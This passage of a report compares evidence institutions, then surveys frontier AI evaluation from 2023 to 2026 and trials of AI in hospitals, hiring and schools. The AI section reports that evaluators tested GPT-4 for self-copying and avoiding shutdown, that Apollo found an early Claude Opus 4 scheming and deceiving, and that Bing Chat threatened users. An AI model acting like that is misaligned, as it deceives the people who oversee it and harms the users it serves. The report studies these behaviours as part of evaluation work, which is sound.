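| CONEVAL | Statute, with autonomy promised in the constitution | Federal budget | Researchers, civic groups | Poverty figures, reports before the budget | Abolished, work transferred |
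| Wellbeing centre | None | Many small funders | Spread thinly across fields | Little | Closed |
| Cochrane's British groups | None | One main funder | Doctors, reviewers | Used by guideline writers | Core grants ended |
| NICE | Statute | Mainly the health department | Patients, doctors, companies | NHS must fund drugs it approves | Operating, threshold changed |
| EEF | Charity | Endowment and other funders | Schools | Schools may use its findings | Operating |
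| 3ie | Nonprofit company | Several donors | Researchers, donors | None | Operating |

Statutes often preserved some of an organisation's work, though they did not save the organisation itself from people determined to close it. Mexican law required somebody to measure poverty, so INEGI had to continue the measurements. The education department reinstated some contracts because Congress had set deadlines for the studies, and the organisations that sued over the withheld money could cite a law. When the wellbeing centre closed, no law required anyone to take over its research.

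The number of funders explains little about which bodies survived. The wellbeing centre had many funders and still ran out of money, while NICE has depended mainly on one department since 1999. A funder's ability to stop paying probably matters more. The White House could hold back the education institute's money even after Congress had voted for it. EEF received £125 million at the start and has outlasted the government that provided it.

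Supporters can help, but they also make demands. The senators wrote to McMahon in the same month that the White House released the withheld funds, though the letter may not have caused the release. NICE has unusually strong supporters because patients, doctors and drug companies all need its decisions, but the drug companies also wanted a higher threshold and got one.

Evidence bodies may be best protected from closure when routine decisions depend on them. Schulman borrows a distinction between institutions that only produce knowledge, those whose findings officials must consider, and those whose findings trigger action. She thinks the Evidence Act aimed to make officials consider findings but often just produced more of them. NICE's findings trigger spending, so if a minister closed it, somebody else would immediately have to decide on each new drug. CONEVAL's reports reached Congress before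 every budget debate, but deputies could still vote as they liked.

Nine bodies are far too few to separate these explanations. NICE has a statute, powerful supporters and a role in routine decisions, so its survival cannot show which of these protected it. CONEVAL's case shows only that a place in the constitution does not protect a body when the government has the votes to amend it. CONEVAL also never received the full autonomy it was promised.

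Politics could also explain much of the pattern. López Obrador's reform abolished six other bodies along with CONEVAL, and the Trump administration cut staff across the government, so we can learn little from either case about how a government treats an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The English bodies that survived have not faced a government that wanted to close them. No minister has yet tried to take back EEF's endowment, so the good protection it seems to offer is untested.

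## AI evaluation by permission from 2023 to 2025

The first outside testers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, could test a model only if its developer let them. They had neither EEF's endowment nor NICE's place in law. In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a small Californian nonprofit, access to early versions of GPT-4. The testers found the model ineffective at copying itself to other computers, getting hold of money and avoiding shutdown. But OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that the testers could not train the model further and never had the version released to the public.

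At the end of 2023 the testing team, under Beth Barnes, became a separate nonprofit called METR. Donations funded it, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. Developers gave it free use of their models, but it took no payment from them for its tests. Apollo Research started in London in 2023 to study whether models deceive people. Philanthropic grants funded its launch, and Rethink Priorities, a research charity, sponsored it. Neither organisation had legal power over developers, and both were still testing models in late 2026.

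### The British and American institutes

In April 2023 British ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and is now called the AI Security Institute. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that from November 2023 the institute built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. The institute is a directorate of the science and technology department and has no statute of its own. No British law obliged developers to give it their models.

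The American institute began the same month inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI. The order directed the department to require developers of high-risk models to share the results of their own red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws (Ho, Martin and Tagal, *The Law of Evaluation*, 2026). It gave the institute no right to run tests itself. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

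Both institutes depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. Several developers agreed at Bletchley Park that governments should test new models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the British institute do so. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company before its release. The American institute also set up a taskforce in November 2024 to pool expertise from other agencies for national security tests.

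Both institutes changed their names and missions in 2025. In February, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons and to leave out bias and free speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on helping industry and assessing foreign rivals' systems. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

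ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the government had hired and fired a director within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

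Two former officials said that the White House had begun to supervise CAISSI's staff informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move might bring the center more money and attention. The center still publishes some work. In November, NIST asked in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comments on CAISSI's draft guidance about measuring uplift, or how much more people can do with AI than without it.

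The British institute has done much better. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it another £120 million, according to *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It still publishes results, including one in December on two models that completed a simulated attack on a company's computer network, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But its legal position is no stronger than CAISSI's. It has grown because successive ministers wanted it to, and a future minister could shrink it.

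### Testing through an interface

Outside testers usually reached a model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests and receive answers. They wrote tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer, gave the model tools such as a command line, ran each task several times and scored the attempts. Even this was an advance on asking questions and reading the replies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

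When a model broke into the computer, testers knew it was capable of doing so, but they learned much less from a failure, because the model might have refused a task it could do or might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. The British institute therefore wanted a version of each model without the training to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. A criminal who stole the model or found a way around its safeguards would not face the refusals that testers did.

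| Question | What a tester could learn through the interface | What else the tester needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | That it can, if it succeeds | A version that doesn't refuse, and time to improve the tools |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Whether the attacks tried so far get through | Knowledge of which safeguards are switched on |
| Why did it behave that way? | Its answer, and sometimes a summary of its reasoning | Its full reasoning and details of its training |
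| Will the public get this version? | Nothing reliable | The developer's records |

Rare behaviour is particularly hard to find in a short test. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of every 1,000. A tester who runs 500 conversations has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If customers have a million conversations with the model, it will happen about 1,000 times. The developer can search its records of those conversations, but an outsider with an API cannot.

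In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools. It added that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access, information and time as common problems for outside evaluators, and says the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

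Developers have good reasons to restrict access too. Someone who obtained a copy of a model without safeguards could misuse it, and a tester's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. RUSI (2026), a British security research institute, consulted 39 experts, some from the leading developers, to work out which risks each kind of access creates and how to reduce them. Early testers had no agreed answers to these questions, so each developer decided for itself how much access was safe.

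### Timing, scope and publication

Developers did most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and classified 68% as internal. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which a developer's own teams assess what a model can do and then its safeguards, with outsiders helping at either stage if the developer thinks it appropriate.

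Developers could still make good use of outside testers. In 2025 Anthropic let Apollo Research test an early version of Claude Opus 4. In Apollo's tests, the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice and said it had largely fixed the problem before the model's release. The test was useful because Apollo got the model early enough for Anthropic to change it. But Anthropic decided whether the fix was good enough, and Apollo could not have stopped the release.

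Evaluators sometimes accepted limits on what they could publish in exchange for more access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. Cochrane's reviewers had refused similar terms for the Tamiflu data, but they were studying a drug that had been on sale for a decade, while METR had about four weeks to evaluate GPT-5. If METR had refused, it would probably have published a less informative report with fewer restrictions.

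Governments have also kept their arrangements private. The Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes much deeper access for outsiders, but one of its options is an assessment that the public never hears about.

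### A licence that barred testing

Customers can also sign away the right to test what they buy. Ho and colleagues describe a fast-growing AI company that offered a leading American law school a licence for its new generative AI platform. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI, but the licence prohibited any "test or review" of the product. Under those terms, the school could have let students and staff use the software but could not have checked how often it was wrong.

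The two sides removed the restriction in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the company included the clause in every contract by default. If it was a default, other customers may have accepted it without noticing. A single anonymous case can't show how common such clauses are.

An American federal agency would have had more protection. Rules from the Office of Management and Budget require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and to avoid contracts that would prevent this testing. Private buyers have to negotiate for the freedom to test, which is easier for a famous law school than for a small clinic.

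To find out whether a model's safeguards work, researchers have to try to break them, and most developers' terms of service forbid this. A developer can close the accounts of researchers who do this without an agreement, or sue them. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor", which would protect people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. Computer security researchers in the United States already had similar protection.

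### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

While testers were asking for access, politicians were arguing about how much evidence they needed before regulating AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

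That year, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho and 15 other researchers argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. They wanted to know the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people could already do. If a chatbot gives a would-be bioterrorist no information that a search engine wouldn't, restricting the chatbot will not make anyone safer. It might be better to check orders for biological materials, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. They cite a 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, in which plans for a biological attack made with help from language models were no more viable than plans made with the internet alone.

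In a fuller version of their argument in 2025, Bommasani and Ho's group called for testing before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers, rather than asking governments to wait. They also suggested agreeing in advance how to respond to each finding. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help build a weapon may still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can.

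Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure and developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Past safety is also weak evidence about a disaster that has not happened before, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful flights.

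Industries have exploited this difficulty. In 1965, a year after the surgeon general concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. Casper and colleagues set his testimony beside the Lofgren letter and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also complain that five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group had not disclosed ties to companies, including a senior post at Meta. The group's 2025 version listed such ties.

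The comparison with tobacco is a good warning about motives, but it can't show that any particular risk from AI is real. Someone who honestly doubts a danger will say much the same as someone paid to deny it. Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument by distinguishing between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or pay for an outside assessment. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence.

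Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. In February 2025 Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute, while the European Union had adopted nine. They accept that the measures would create paperwork and that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but reply that voters and legislators would still have to decide on those rules, and would know more when they did. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute, since lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, in case the records are later used against them in court.

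The two groups therefore agree on most of what governments should do first. Both want more testing, disclosure and incident reporting, and both use tobacco as an example of how calls for evidence can delay action. They differ mainly over what should happen while the evidence is missing. Since 1962, American drug law has barred companies from marketing a drug without adequate studies, whereas Newsom's veto settled the question in the developers' favour. Casper and colleagues' 15 measures fall between the two, since they would require a developer to produce evidence but still allow it to release the model.

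Casper's group makes the stronger argument about timing. By 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their assessments of the biological risk from their own models, so the reassuring RAND result was already out of date. A legislature that had waited for solid evidence about the models of 2023 would have received it after people had moved on to more capable ones. But Bommasani's group is right that a rule can target the wrong danger, and frequent testing would help prevent that too.

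### Trust and money

Developers found evaluators credible enough to quote in system cards, but this is weak evidence of credibility because a developer gains from an outsider's approval. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science of evaluation.

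This problem remains even when an evaluator refuses developers' fees. METR avoided depending on the companies it tested but had to rely on donors, and the people most willing to fund tests of catastrophic risk are those who already worry about it. These donors may want accurate answers, but a critic who thinks the risk is imaginary has no particular reason to trust them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred among the funders of outside evaluations more often than chance would explain. Developers had funded some of the organisations that evaluated them. The study could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclosed.

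The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further, saying that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. This is too strong, since the British institute works for a government and academics test public models without an invitation. The claim is nearly true of tests before release, because even the institutes needed the developer's consent.

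### What companies did with the findings

Casper later led a study of whether outside evaluations had any influence. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler extracted 1,120 findings from these reports and classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

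Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then searched for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

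The 86% may overstate how often companies did nothing, because a developer that read about a weakness and quietly corrected it, or announced a fix without saying who had found the problem, would count as not responding. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits and of showing attackers where to look. They had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. But even if companies had secretly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 of the 179 significant risks (43%) would still have gone unanswered.

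The study may overstate the evaluators' influence in some cases, because a company that credits an outsider with a fix might have made it anyway. It also covers only published findings. Testers give some of their most useful results to developers privately before release, when a model is easiest to change, and those results may have had more effect than the published ones, or none. Deciding whether a response is proportionate takes some judgment, and Casper had already argued for stronger rules, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the classification.

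Of the significant AI risks, 14% had a documented response, close to the roughly 12% of 3ie products that directly changed a policy or programme. But one would expect the AI rate to be much higher, because each of the 179 findings described a hazard that developers' own frameworks treat as serious.

Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up. Such rules could let developers reject findings but require a public answer to each one, so that outsiders could at least tell a quiet fix from a decision to do nothing.

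## Tests of AI in use from 2021 to 2026

Most of the evaluators in the Belfer Center's study examined models, but people usually encounter AI in a hospital, a school, an office or a job application. Deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) claim, for example, that a tool saves time, finds disease, teaches children or hires fairly. Whether such a claim is true depends partly on the staff and the people they serve, so testing the model alone cannot settle it. American hospitals had evidence of this before ChatGPT was released.

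### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell that sepsis has begun. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, offered a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

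Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan tested the model on the records of 27,697 of their university's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an area under the curve of 0.63. The model flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It caught the other 843, so about one in eight of its flags was correct. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model gave doctors new information in about one of every 38 stays it flagged.

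Epic and the researchers got different figures mainly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing records to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Warnings that late are of little use to a doctor, who is already treating the patient, though Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong.

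Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In August 2022, Epic released a new model that used an international consensus definition of sepsis and that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan team's study came out, so by Epic's account the study did not prompt the work.

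Many hospitals were slow to replace Epic's old sepsis model after the company updated it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Epic showing that in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. This was four years after a leading medical journal published the Michigan results, and no rule had required those organisations to switch off the old model or explain why they kept it.

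Wong and colleagues tested Epic's new sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures, and the new model beat the old one at every site. It still raised many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Michigan, the researchers excluded 30% of the sepsis cases because the patients fell ill within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on scores that early.

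The alerts may also have made the model's performance look slightly better than it was. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Epic now cites the 2026 test as independent validation, according to TechTarget.

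### New York's hiring audits

The Michigan researchers could check Epic's model because their hospital held the patients' records. A rejected job applicant has no records of the other applicants, so New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to make employers arrange bias audits of their hiring software. The law took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring software.

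In New York City, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year. Under guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), employers must also notify applicants and publish a summary of the latest audit and the date they began using the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio.

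Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool just meets the threshold. Now suppose another 50 women applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The true rate for women is then 50 out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.67. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that missing data of this kind could push many of the published results below 0.8. The city's law would allow the employer to use the tool either way, because it requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio.

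For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The students could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer broke the law or was never covered by it.

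Employers also had reasons not to publish audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while an audit that showed discrimination could help someone bring a lawsuit for much more. In the audits that the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools are fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result could easily have decided that the law did not cover its tool.

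Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue). The city kept no central collection. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, so only people who had saved a copy could compare the two years. The law also didn't require anyone to measure how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants, so even a complete audit can't show whether the software made hiring fairer.

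In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same 32, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agreed to most of the recommendations. The department that enforces the law has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research division, according to another law firm, WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

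The law had reproduced much of Gujarat's old system for auditing pollution. Employers chose and paid their auditors, and the authorities seldom checked the results. The law was weaker in one respect, because employers, unlike factories in Gujarat, could decide for themselves whether it covered their systems.

### From good answers to better lives

Epic's model and New York's audits show how easily people can measure something related to a claim without testing the claim itself. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels of evaluation to distinguish the two. The levels cover whether the model behaves as it should, whether people use the product, whether it changes what users think, feel and do, and whether it improves their lives. The framework began at the Agency Fund, which supports charities building AI products, and J-PAL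 republished it.

At the first level, experts write ideal answers to typical questions and score the AI system's answers against them. Abrol and colleagues give examples from a helpline on which an AI system answers pregnant women's questions. One woman has had a headache and been vomiting since the previous morning, and can't see properly. The system connects her to a nurse and scores 14 out of 15 for relevance, empathy and completeness. Another woman asks whether it is normal to feel hot and itchy all the time. The system tells her that it is, and to seek help if it continues, and scores 12.

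The experts' answer to her also said to seek help if the itching was severe, which can be a sign of a liver disorder that endangers the baby. In an average score, the missing warning counts like a lapse in empathy, so Abrol and colleagues want funders to see the rate of unsafe answers as well. Developers also have to repeat the test, because the same question can get different answers and commercial models change often.

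The other three levels need real users. For example, a charity with 20,000 registered pregnant women might offer the helpline to 10,000 of them, chosen by lottery. At the second level, it might find that 6,000 women use the service, and it could test whether shorter or longer replies make them more likely to return. Frequent use isn't necessarily a good sign, because a woman may write again if the first answer confused her.

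At the third level, the charity asks whether women act differently. Suppose 1,000 women in each group develop a danger sign, and 600 of those without the helpline get to a clinic within a day, compared with 700 of those offered it. The helpline has then led 100 more women to get prompt care.

The fourth level is the number of women and babies who come to harm. If prompt care prevents serious harm in one in ten of those extra visits, the helpline protects 10 women. With 200 serious cases in the comparison group, the helpline group would have 190, and chance alone often produces a gap of 20. A trial would need about 300,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The charity would do better to choose a more common outcome, or to pool its results with those of similar helplines. It also has to choose the right comparison. If the AI system will replace nurses who answer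 the phone, the charity would learn very little from a trial that compared it with no helpline.

Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand a trial of effects on people's lives until a product has passed the earlier levels, since a helpline that gives bad answers or that nobody uses is unlikely to improve anyone's health. This is sensible, but it gives developers an excuse to go on publishing user numbers for years. If a trial is slow, though, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

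In December 2025 the Center for Global Development (CGD) invited 30 experts to London to criticise the framework. CGD's *The London Convening* reports that the experts wanted a minimum standard for each level, because many charities and governments can't afford the most advanced methods. They also warned that a product may help the average user but harm others. The helpline might work well for women with their own phones but expose women who share one with their husbands. The organisers planned a public handbook that they would keep updating.

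### What the trials measured

EEF, the English schools charity, published a trial in December 2024 that tested whether ChatGPT saves teachers time on lesson planning. In the trial, 259 science teachers from 68 secondary schools were randomly assigned to two groups. One group used ChatGPT, with a short guide, to plan lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, and the other agreed not to use generative AI. Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on this planning, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others, a saving of 31%. An independent panel reviewed samples of the lesson materials and noticed no difference in quality.

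The teachers reported their own hours and knew which group they were in, which can greatly affect the results. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, and METR later concluded that newer ones were probably speeding programmers up. But people's estimates of their own time are no more reliable than before. EEF's trial also didn't measure what the pupils learned, so it supports only the claim that ChatGPT saves teachers time.

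Doctors' software can automatically record the time they spend on notes. In 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a trial in *NEJM AI* of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. They randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two products or to neither for two months. Doctors offered Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than those offered neither product. Doctors offered Microsoft's product spent 1.7% less, a difference that could have been due to chance. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the trial measured the effect of making the tools available. A doctor who used one all day might save more time. The results suggest that the choice of product might matter, which a hospital would not have learned from reading about AI scribes in general.

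In one education experiment, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot got better grades in practice but did worse in a later exam without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported the trial, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, in *PNAS* in 2025. Some classes practised maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that held back the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

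A school that looked only at practice grades would have bought either product and thought it a success. Better teaching tools have appeared since, and a later trial was more encouraging. Google and Eedi, a maths-teaching company, randomly assigned 165 pupils in five British schools to different kinds of help in online chats. In one kind, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and human tutors checked each one. Pupils who got this help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, while pupils helped by human tutors alone solved 60.7%. The trial was small, and the developer helped to run it. Education studies that developers helped to run have usually reported larger effects.

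The same gap between the task and its purpose appeared in Kenyan clinics. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant. Outside doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. On the helpline's scale, the study had reached the third level but not the fourth.

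The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. A team that had made 100 code changes and 10 releases a month would now make up to 280 changes and 13 releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. A manager who told the board only about the 180% increase would be accurate but would give a very misleading account of what the company had gained.

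### Who should test deployments

In 2025 the British government announced that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had saved 20,000 civil servants an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure came from the users' own estimates, without a comparison group. The business department ran a separate evaluation and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

In *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?*, Imogen Parker (2025) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, argues that Britain needs a permanent body to produce better evidence. The centre she proposes would start from a problem, such as slow decisions on benefits, and compare AI with other solutions, including the cost of each. It would also keep a public record of pilots so that councils could avoid repeating each other's mistakes. A parliamentary committee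 had already complained that nobody systematically collected what departments learned from their pilots.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University, plans to collect evidence on a larger scale. Schwartz and Waters (*Real-World AI Evaluation*, 2026) divide evidence into three layers: what a model can do in principle, what happened in one setting, and what happens across many settings over time. They think decision-makers mostly lack the third. FRAME would give thousands of people realistic tasks to do with commercial AI systems and record when they corrected the system, worked around it or gave up. It would also run the same tasks in scripted chatbot sessions to see how far real use differs from ideal use, and regularly publish measures such as how often people had to redo the AI's work.

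FRAME's approach would be quicker than a trial in every hospital or transport company, and organisations could use it without handing over private data. But its panel members would do practice tasks, without patients waiting or a manager watching. Recording how people use a tool also doesn't show how they would have managed without it. Sponsors would support the tests and help design the tasks, so FRAME will need firm rules about what happens when a sponsor's favourite product does badly.

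Private evaluators would welcome some common standards. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she has to work out what "good" means with every client. Shea Brown of BABL AI, an assurance firm, says clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. Both sell evaluations and would gain from a larger market, though their remarks also make the current market look bad.

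There is a fairly strong case against a separate centre, which Parker doesn't discuss. The outcomes that matter are specific to each field. EEF could test ChatGPT quickly because it already knew how to recruit schools and work with independent evaluators. It can also compare an AI tutor with a human one or with a better textbook. A centre devoted to AI would have to build similar relationships in every service at once. It might also come to favour AI as a solution, since its budget would depend on ministers thinking AI is important.

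Like the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, an AI centre would be relevant to every department, but no single department would be responsible for it. If it were as small as most What Works centres, it could afford few trials of its own. There is also not yet much research on AI in public services for it to summarise.

Still, the existing centres don't cover every tool. None is responsible for office software such as Copilot, which is the same product in a tax office and a planning department. Parker also points out that the other centres may lack the technical knowledge to judge a new AI tool, and she wants her centre to help them as well as run its own reviews. A small team that lent them specialists and kept the record of pilots would meet much of that need, while people who know the schools and hospitals continued to run the trials.

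## AI audit laws and evaluators inside companies in 2026

Hospitals and schools can test an AI product once they have bought it. But outsiders can see how a developer trains its next model, or what its AI agents do on its own computers, only if the developer gives them access. In 2026, two leading developers began giving outsiders this access, and one American state passed a law that will require yearly audits.

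In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to grade how much an outside check is worth. Miles Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. His 47 co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who might carry them out, and Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had taken opposite sides in the dispute over evidence-based AI policy. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

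### Four levels of assurance

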